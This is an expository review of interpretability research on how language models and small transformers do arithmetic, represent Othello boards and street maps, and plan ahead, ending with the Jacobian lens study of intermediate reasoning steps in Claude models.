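Ameisen and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "36+59=". The model uses several paths at once, one of which handles only the last digits. On that path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths add approximate values, such as something near 36 and something near 60, to get a sum near 92. Together, the two results make 95 the best answer.

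Interventions mostly confirmed this. Suppressing the "ends in 6" feature disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as it would if it had added 9 + 9 in the units and kept the tens. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

The features for pairs of last digits amount to a small lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason why the network needs some such step. Consider a unit that receives one contribution f from the first number and another, g, from the second, and is active when their total is positive. Whatever f and g are,

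[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If the unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right is positive too. The unit must then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't be a detector for "the sum is 5". This argument resembles the proof about connected figures in *Perceptrons*, and in both cases adding a layer removes the limit. Here, the first layer can detect particular pairs and the next can combine all the pairs with the same sum.

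Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers. Ameisen and colleagues describe the process as several intermediate heuristics rather than a single coherent program.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study from Goodfire, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions that involve addition without stating it, such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does this although it represents the months as points on a circle, and moving six places round that circle would have been a natural method.

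The researchers showed this by swapping activations between prompts. When they inserted activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February. When they inserted activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it answered 14, or sometimes 114. The model often fails on harder questions such as "twenty months after October", but the swap still revealed the correct sum, here 30, for 63% of such questions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

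Much of the computation happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group's outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum on the clock with that period. For "four hours after 18:00", the clocks with periods 5, 10 and 20 all point to 2, and the clock with period 2 points to "even". This leaves 2, 22, 42 and so on, so the model needs a longer period or a rough estimate of size to pick 22. Disabling just the two neurons for odd and even shifted probability to neighbouring answers.

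The study also comes closer to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. A neuron in Llama multiplies two separate readings of its input. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one number from each reading, and the trigonometric identity requires products of that kind. But for ordinary sums, all the neurons mix the two numbers in both readings. The detailed account covers only one model. Feucht and colleagues also had to amplify the circular signals tenfold to steer the answers, which suggests that other parts of the network contribute.

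### One mechanism at two levels

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because they can both be true of the same neuron. For example, a neuron that is active for answers ending in 8 is a heuristic for a digit pattern in the first study's account, and in the Goodfire study's account it could be one of several neurons whose outputs add up to an arrow on the clock with ten marks.

Neuron counts fit this reading. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, repeated the classification for addition in Llama-3-8B. The most common labels were digit patterns in the answer (808 neurons) and remainders of the answer (596), ahead of ranges (387). A neuron that was part of the clock method would often get one of the first two labels. Ameisen and colleagues likewise interpret the paths they found as high- and low-precision versions of the clock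 method, but they also found features that the method doesn't explain, such as one for numbers that begin with 95.

The disagreement is about how the heuristics are organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe them as an unordered combination, but the heuristics form groups with matching periods whose outputs point to the right answer, which would be a strange coincidence if they were unrelated. This is good evidence of a common scheme for adding small numbers. The evidence is weaker for other operations. The helix fit less well when numbers had to be multiplied by 1.5 or divided by 5, and multiplication in Llama3-8B needed 20 attention heads, compared with six for addition, so multiplication may be closer to an unordered combination.

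### Three tests for an algorithm

One way to tell a general algorithm from a set of heuristics is by the length of its description. Column addition takes a few lines, and so does rotation, which turns each number into an angle on each clock, adds the angles, and chooses the answer that fits best. A catalogue of heuristics needs 3,200 entries for addition alone. That is still far shorter than a list of all 90,601 sums of two numbers up to 300, so the catalogue isn't plain memorisation either. However, the short description of rotation leaves out the features that don't fit it and doesn't account for part of the model's performance.

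A second test is the range of inputs on which the mechanism gives the right answer. Column addition done correctly never fails, whereas GPT-J gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. Clocks whose longest period is 100 represent 14 and 114 identically, which may be why both appeared in the swaps from questions about months. Accuracy also depends on how the problem is written. Naganna and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B solved 75.4% of multiplications in ordinary symbols, 96.9% in Python code and 65.3% in word problems. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier tests in which models that were good at standard addition did badly with unfamiliar symbols, or treated A + B differently from B + A.

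The models do much better on the third test, reuse across tasks. The same 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are used for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for 6 + 9 is also active in journal citations when a volume number ending in 6 and the journal's founding date imply a year ending in 5. Naganna and colleagues found a core set of neurons that matter for symbols, code and word problems. Copying these neurons' activations from a format in which the model solved a problem to one in which it had failed corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. But the model had already worked out the answer in the successful run, so the result is stronger evidence that the formats share a way of representing answers than that the model uses a general procedure.

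Addition of small numbers therefore passes the reuse test, nearly passes the description test, and fails the range test. This supports only part of the premise that known circuits are shallow heuristics. The circuits are shallow, since the main step in Llama-3.1-8B takes place in one layer, but "heuristic" describes the individual neurons better than what they compute together.

### Long sums, in the head and in writing

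Llama's tokenizer splits numbers of 1,000 or more into several tokens, so the model has to produce a longer sum one token at a time, and a carry may have to pass through many tokens. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for separate digit positions, and presents them as evidence that models do arithmetic "not merely through heuristics". The carry is the step most prone to error. According to *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it, with some noise. In 47 + 52 the units add up to 9, or 0.9 of a carry, which should round down to zero. In 48 + 52 they add up to 10, or exactly one carry, so a small error is enough to confuse the two cases.

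Errors of this kind turn up in much larger models. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that every frontier model tested did poorly as numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake, shifting one number out of line with the other and getting a borderline carry wrong, made up 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. (All three models date from 2025 and have successors.) The carry errors largely fit a simple model in which each borderline column goes wrong independently with probability p, so a sum with n such columns escapes these errors with probability

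(1 − p)ⁿ

With random digits, 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10. If p, the chance of an error in one of these borderline columns, were 2%, a model would add two 100-digit numbers correctly about 68% of the time, since the sum would have about 19 such columns, but it would add two 1,000-digit numbers correctly only about 2% of the time. A correct procedure with noisy steps would also produce errors like these, so a decline in accuracy with length is not by itself evidence of a bag of heuristics.

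A more direct test is to change a carry inside the network and see whether the answer changes to match. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried this with Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on problems where flipping one carry should change exactly one digit. Probes could read the carry from the activations. But replacing activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts, and a method that learns which part to replace produced it in at most 12.5% of cases. The model may spread the carry over many places, or the interventions may have missed the right one. Dalton notes that, to his knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm.

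The transformer architecture doesn't seem to prevent models from learning a systematic carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on four-digit multiplication explicitly represented the carry once the format put a space before each digit of the answer. The paper describes this as consistent with the heuristics in large models, because their training data "never forced a systematic carry". If that is right, the limit is in what models learn, and different training data might remove it.

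The measured benefit of writing out the steps is modest for small open models, even though it should make carrying easier. After its full training, Olmo-3-7B gained 6.2 percentage points from written steps on problems it finished both with and without them, but it often failed to finish six-digit problems. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested models on 700 sums of 5 to 35 digits, asking for the answer alone, for ordinary written steps, or for a strict procedure that handles one column per step. At almost every length, several models did worse with the strict procedure than with the better of the other two methods. One model wrote the correct new carry in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always guessed the same value. Each step required adding only one column, so that model's difficulty was in following the procedure.

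## World models and local rules: evidence from board games and maps

In board games and journeys, each move changes the situation that later moves depend on, whereas adding two small numbers gives a network almost nothing to keep track of. Researchers can therefore use games and journeys to test whether a network represents the situation itself or only has rules that link earlier tokens to likely next ones.

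A world model is an internal representation of a domain's state and rules that the network uses to produce its output. In a board game, the state is the position, and the rules determine which moves are legal and what each move changes. A set of local rules, like the heuristics for arithmetic, produces output without such a representation. If the local rules cover every case, they give the same outputs as a world model, and the difference shows only in the network's activations or in its performance on unfamiliar tasks.

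World models also differ in which questions people can use them to answer. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a spectrum proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, running from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system) to a simulator. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier.

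### A formal definition

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give an exact definition for domains with a finite number of states. A model M has recovered the domain W if, for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q,

L_M(s) = L_W(q)

Here L_W(q) is the set of continuations that the rules allow from q, and L_M(s) is the set of continuations to which the model gives more than a negligible probability after s. Two sequences that lead to the same state must therefore allow the same continuations, and two that lead to different states must differ in at least one allowed continuation.

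Although a model that never gets a next token wrong satisfies this definition, one that is almost always right may be far from satisfying it. The researchers' example is a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 is right whenever no column is full. With 1,000 rows, it is right in more than 99% of states, even though it contains no information about the board.

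The definition concerns outputs only, so a complete enough set of local rules would satisfy it too.

### The board inside OthelloGPT

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

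Kenneth Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named a square, and the data contained no description of the board. The network's top prediction was illegal only about once in 10,000 moves. Small neural networks, used as probes, could read the contents of each square from OthelloGPT's activations with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% when probing an untrained network. Simpler linear probes did badly, which left room for doubt about whether OthelloGPT itself represented the board. Mitchell (2025) points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that a powerful probe could work out the board by itself from a compressed copy of the move list.

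*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. Linear probes were only about 75% accurate when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", but 99.5% accurate when they were "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to whose turn it was.

They also changed discs from "yours" to "mine" in the network's representation of the board by adding the probe's direction for "mine" to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 2.72 without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li's group had already made such edits by a more complicated method, even for boards that no legal game can reach. These results are strong evidence that the network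 represents the state of the game and uses it.

From about the middle of the game, though, the network sometimes computes the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it doesn't rely only on the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves.

### How the network computes the board

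In 2024, a group of student researchers studied how OthelloGPT works out who owns each square. Their best guess was that the model combines many independent rules, each for a small part of the board, but they could not rule out that it also uses a more general algorithm.

Their clearest example is neuron L1N421 (neuron 421 in layer 1, which is the second layer because numbering starts from zero). Its rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. The table gives three positions in which the rule applies, with "theirs" meaning the player who has just moved and "mine" the player who moves next.

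| B4, C4, D4 before the move | Captured on this line | B4, C4, D4 after the move | The rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| mine, mine, theirs | B4 and C4 | theirs, theirs, theirs | right |
| mine, theirs, empty | B4 | theirs, theirs, empty | wrong about D4 |
| mine, mine, empty | nothing | mine, mine, empty | wrong about all three |

In the last case, the move to A4 must have been legal because of a capture along some other line. The neuron responds the same way in all these cases because it detects whether squares are occupied, not whose pieces are on them. That makes sense so early in the network, since occupancy depends only on which squares appear in the move list, whereas ownership depends on every capture so far. Nanda and colleagues could read occupancy with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads. When L1N421 is wrong, later layers usually correct the mistake. The students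 saw the network's estimate for a square move back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were adding up many fallible rules.

Other neurons detect the patterns that make a move legal. There are 1,036 of these patterns, each consisting of an empty square, a line of opposing discs and one of the player's own discs at the end. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons matched a group of patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. (F1 combines the share of a neuron's activations that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and a perfect score is 1.) In layers 4 to 6 alone, neurons that each served a single move covered 75.2% of all patterns at the 0.99 threshold. Coverage was 90.6% when the threshold was 0.9 and neurons serving more than one move also counted.

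The ablation results were weaker. Disabling a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. In the last layer, disabling one raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there seem to suppress moves. Disabling one neuron should have little effect if several detect the same pattern, but in that case a neuron's near-perfect match with a rule is little evidence of how much the network depends on it.

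Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules automatically. They fitted each neuron with a decision tree that predicts its activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then disabled all the neurons whose trees matched one pattern. When that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell by 5.7 percentage points, compared with 3.1 when a different pattern made it legal. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but other mechanisms also support the same moves. More than half of the layer's neurons did not fit a short rule this well. Singh and colleagues also cite later work on "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and are not rule-based in this sense.

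### Was a neater method available?

A person would play through the game, updating the board after each move, but a transformer can't do this in a single forward pass. Which discs a move captures depends on who owned them before, which depends on earlier captures. A layer can only read what lower layers have computed at earlier positions, so the early layers at move 21 can't use the finished board from move 20, which appears in a late layer. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board move by move would take 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game. OthelloGPT has eight, so making many estimates in parallel and correcting them in later layers may be close to the best it can do. A network that wrote out the board after each move would not have this problem.

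A related reply is that any algorithm looks like a collection of local checks when it runs in parallel. As with arithmetic, the better question is whether a short description generates the checks. The legal-move patterns have such a description. Each is defined by a square, one of eight directions, and a number of opposing discs that must be followed by one of the player's own. A row of eight squares allows 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 patterns in each direction. The eight rows and eight columns, with two directions each, give 672 patterns, and the diagonals add 364, for a total of 1,036.

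This weakens the claim that the network has only an arbitrary collection of rules. It doesn't show that training found the short description, since the network has separate neurons for separate squares. If one pattern never occurred in training, a program based on the short description would still handle it, while a network that learned each pattern separately might not. None of these studies withheld a pattern from training to test this.

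OthelloGPT is also very large for such a simple task, as the students warned. With 25 million parameters, it has room for hundreds of special cases, whereas a language model has far more to learn per parameter and may have to use the same mechanisms for many cases. This objection is plausible but untested here, because testing it would require the same rule-by-rule analysis on networks of several sizes.

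Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, read the Othello evidence as clearly favouring world models. They trained seven models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Trained on the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Their internal representations were also so similar that a simple linear mapping could largely turn one model's into another's. However, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. The similarity suggests that different networks learn much the same representation of the board, but they could all be computing it with local rules.

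### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied their definition to a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on sequences of directions, such as "east, north", from three kinds of route: shortest routes between two points, shortest routes with simulated traffic, and random walks. The models did very well by ordinary standards. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes without traffic were the shortest possible.

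The stricter tests compared pairs of sequences. If two sequences led to the same intersection with the same destination, the model should have allowed the same continuations after both. If they led to different states, it should have recognized which continuations were valid after only one of them. The researchers also ran these tests on two Othello networks from Li's group, one of them trained on championship games.

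| Training data | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The problem also showed in navigation when the researchers forced detours. Replacing 1% of turns with other legal ones cut the first model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, but the random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes when half of all turns were detours.

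The scores for how often a model treats two sequences alike when they lead to the same state are fairly sensitive to the method. A pair of sequences fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations gets more than 1% probability after one sequence but not after the other. Lowering the threshold to 0.01% raises the random-walk model's score from about 0.5 to 0.79.

The last row of the table matters most for the argument about limits. It shows that OthelloGPT, the network with L1N421 and hundreds of pattern neurons, passes almost perfectly, so a mechanism made largely of local rules can behave like a coherent world model. Training data seems to account for much of the difference between networks, since random games and walks cover odd situations that experts and taxi drivers avoid. But the random datasets were also much larger, with 20 million random Othello games against about 140,000 championship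 games, so the effects of variety and quantity are hard to separate.

### From Kepler to Newton

A network might follow a domain's rules perfectly but be unable to use them for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained networks small new tasks. If a network has a world model, what it learns from a few examples should depend on the domain's true state.

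Their main case is planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

which depends on two masses and the distance r between them. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict positions in 10 million simulated sequences with almost no error. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance doesn't appear at all. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

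Othello gave a more mixed result. The researchers assigned random labels to boards, fine-tuned a transformer on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board. Training on Othello games beforehand did not help: the trained network scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained network tended to treat boards alike if they had the same legal moves, which was all its original task required. Yet when the task was to judge which player had more discs, prior training raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%, so the network had learned a good deal about the board.

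Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to details of the design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. Neighbouring bins began training with unrelated vectors, so the network had to learn from data that they were close together, and it only partly succeeded. In experiments on simple waves, the remaining error followed

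1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where R² measures how well the learned positions match the real ones, V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the bins therefore calls for about 2.2 times as much data, and with 7,000 bins the gains from more data slowed markedly.

The researchers gave the network continuous coordinates and added noise to its inputs in training, which made it more robust to its own errors. Given 100 earlier positions, it still didn't learn Newton's law. Its activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the network was given only two positions, its activations encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Newton's law requires two positions because they give a location and a velocity.

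With a long context, then, the network had a coherent model, but it was Kepler's rather than Newton's. Kepler's model also gave better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so nothing in training favored Newton's. This looks like a limit on learning that more data might not overcome, although a small design change did. Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that AI needs built-in constraints to discover laws, but they show this only for one simple physical system.

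### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that networks with identical outputs can differ internally in ways that affect what they could learn next. Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where users picked the images they liked from a set of 15, and a program made variations of the small networks that generated them. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so one picture shows the network's response to every possible input. Each neuron's activity can be drawn in the same way.

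One evolved Picbreeder network draws a skull. A second network of the same design started with random weights and was trained to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the standard training method. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. A single neuron whose output is the same for x and −x can produce this symmetry, because everything built on it is symmetric too. The trained network is a patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull's mouth open or one eye wink, but in the trained network it produces meaningless distortions.

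Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network do the same job in different contexts, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. They cite the rule of L1N421 and the arithmetic heuristics as signs of it in larger networks. They infer that scaling can improve performance without improving representations. Fracture would do most harm where data are sparse, including at the frontiers of knowledge, and benchmarks might not detect it.

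They also describe how scale might fix it. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such sums right for every kind of object. It may have replaced separate counting procedures with a single one, a change they call "holistic unification", or it may have had enough separate procedures to cover every case.

The skull experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. A network trained on only one skull gains nothing from representing symmetry once instead of twice, whereas the people on Picbreeder had chosen symmetric pictures long before the skull appeared. The researchers suggest training on two skulls, then four, then eight, but leave this for future work. They also cite an earlier experiment in which evolution towards a fixed target picture also produced bloated networks, which suggests that the fixed target, more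 than gradient descent, is the cause.

### Evidence from large language models

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* gives Mitchell's 2025 assessment of the Othello debate. The linear probe results impressed Mitchell, who tried with collaborators to disprove them and failed. After the students' findings, however, Mitchell compared OthelloGPT to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions by piling up corrections. Such a model is neither compact nor easy to adapt, for instance to a 10-by-10 board, though that example is a little unfair because OthelloGPT has no tokens for the extra squares. Mitchell concluded that claims of abstract world models in language models "are not yet supported by strong evidence", and suggested that people form abstractions partly because their memory and energy are limited, and that machines might need similar constraints.

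Direct tests on large models are few and mostly small. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested GPT-4 on puzzles about three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it judged further clues the same way for both sets in only 21% of cases. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But the models were not told that the numbers were forces, so they had to recognise the problem as well as solve it. All of these models now have much stronger successors.

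The signs are somewhat better for more recent models. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which builds on the work of Kumar's group, reports that the more striking evidence of fracture comes from older or smaller models. It also interprets simple, regular shapes in language models' activations as a sign that the models represent some topics well. One explanation it mentions is that models memorise until the training data become large enough relative to the model, and only then begin to generalise. Better answers alone can't confirm this, because a model that had learned more separate procedures would also give better answers. Researchers would have to check, for example, whether a model uses the same circuit to count chickens as to count pencils.

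## Planning and general-purpose reasoning inside the network

A network could represent a board or a street map accurately and still use it only to pick the next legal move. To plan, it has to work out something about a later step and use that to choose the current one. Rules that link recent tokens directly to likely next ones don't do this, so a planning circuit would be a counterexample to the premise that the known circuits are shallow heuristics.

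### Choosing the rhyme first

A rhyming couplet is a convenient test of planning because the last word of the second line has to rhyme and also make sense. A poet who doesn't look ahead may reach the end of the line with no word that does both. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a line ending in "habit".

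A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar result with a different method. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model's activations at the start of the second line already contained "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The researchers then replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations and changed nothing else. The line now ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is the best evidence of planning, because that word leads up to the rhyme.

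The plan covers only one short line, in a form that is common in training data. Still, it has two dependent steps. The model first selects a target, then selects words that lead to it.

### Looking ahead in chess

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a separate search program, but they studied the network alone, which suggests a move after a single forward pass. The network is a transformer that treats the 64 squares much as a language model treats tokens.

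In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. Activations on the squares of these future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move. Some attention heads also carried information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones.

The chess result is a stronger case of planning than the couplet, because a chess plan has to allow for the opponent's reply. But the evidence comes from selected positions, and Leela was trained partly on the results of its own search program. That training rewarded looking ahead far more directly than training on ordinary text does.

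### Searching a graph

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) tests whether small transformers can learn a search procedure from examples. Each problem gives a list of one-way connections between points, a start, and a goal. The network must output the next point on a route to the goal.

Simple proofs have the same form. Suppose every mammal is warm-blooded and has fur, warm-blooded animals can shiver, and animals with fur shed. To prove that Alice, a mammal, can shiver, one has to start by inferring that she is warm-blooded, because inferring that she has fur leads only to the conclusion that she sheds. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, the number of steps one must search to tell which choice is right. A model that writes out its reasoning step by step may still need to do this search inside a forward pass to avoid a wrong choice.

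The training data made a big difference. In ordinary random graphs, the lookahead is usually one or two, and larger values become exponentially rarer. A network trained on such graphs did badly on longer searches, even at lookaheads that had occurred in its training data. Saparov and colleagues built a balanced dataset in which all lookaheads up to 20 were equally common and shortcuts didn't help. A network of the same design, with only six layers, became nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tested. A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

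To find out how the network searched, they disturbed its attention weights one at a time and traced which parts of the input each important one depended on. Their reconstruction is a short general procedure. For every point, the network stores the set of points that it knows to be reachable from there. Each layer then merges these sets. If point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer records that point 5 is reachable from point 1. Joining two routes of equal length doubles the distance covered, so n rounds of merging can cover up to

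2ⁿ steps

and four rounds are enough for a lookahead of 16. All points do this in parallel, which suits a transformer well.

A transformer can therefore learn a general algorithm by ordinary training when heuristics don't work. But as the graphs grew, the task became harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't solve the problem. Letting the network write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but the network still struggled on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training.

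This is fairly direct evidence for a limit of learning, because earlier theoretical work shows that suitable weights exist, yet training increasingly failed to find them. But these were small networks that learned a single task from scratch, and a large model might bring useful skills from its other training. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyses how transformers learn depth-first search, which follows one route until it reaches a dead end and then backs up. The procedure has to keep track of visited points because the graphs contain loops. Its proof that training can succeed under stated assumptions is compatible with experiments in which training fails on larger graphs, so the question of scale remains open.

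### The Jacobian lens

A network could contain separate circuits for rhymes, chess and graphs and still lack general-purpose reasoning. Circuits that developed for different purposes would also need a way to use one another's results. Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found a mechanism for this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models.

They began by looking for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to. Take the residual stream h(ℓ, t) at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to this vector affects the final-layer vectors at the same position and at all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, and it gives the change in each entry of a final vector per unit of change in each entry of h. On a single prompt, it mixes what the activation generally disposes the model to say with how that particular context uses it. To isolate the general part,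 the researchers averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all prompts and all t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies this matrix to an activation and then converts the result into token scores in the usual way:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

Here W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the network's standard rescaling step. In effect, a single matrix replaces all the remaining layers. The output is a ranked list of tokens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

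The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could produce any activation. The J-space is therefore defined as the set of vectors that combine only a few of them, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and it has meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones just show the next token.

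The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and that people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. The argument about limits depends only on whether a model's circuits share results through such a workspace.

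### Silent intermediate steps

To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, the researchers exchanged one concept for another. They measured how much of the "spider" direction and the "ant" direction an activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the two directions, c holds the two amounts, and σ swaps the amounts. For example, σ would change c from (3, 0.2) to (0.2, 3). After the swap, the model's answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6.

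On 50 questions with one unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers directly. If the animal swap worked only because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

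The researchers also built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part usually carried only 10–15% of the variation but had a larger effect on the answers. Swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part did so on 28%, and on just 6% when the researchers kept the concept's J-space content fixed.

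Arithmetic gives the clearest picture of successive steps. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5, and patching with a separate method located the steps at the same depths. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers swapped individual steps, and each of these swaps made the implied answer the model's top prediction:

| Swap | Implied answer |
|---|---|
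| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 |
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 |

Substituting 63 led to different answers depending on which step's result it replaced, so later circuits do operate on that number. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first sum apparently takes place outside the J-space, perhaps in specialised neurons like those in Llama, and only its result becomes available to the next step. A bag of heuristics for small sums can be one component of a longer calculation.

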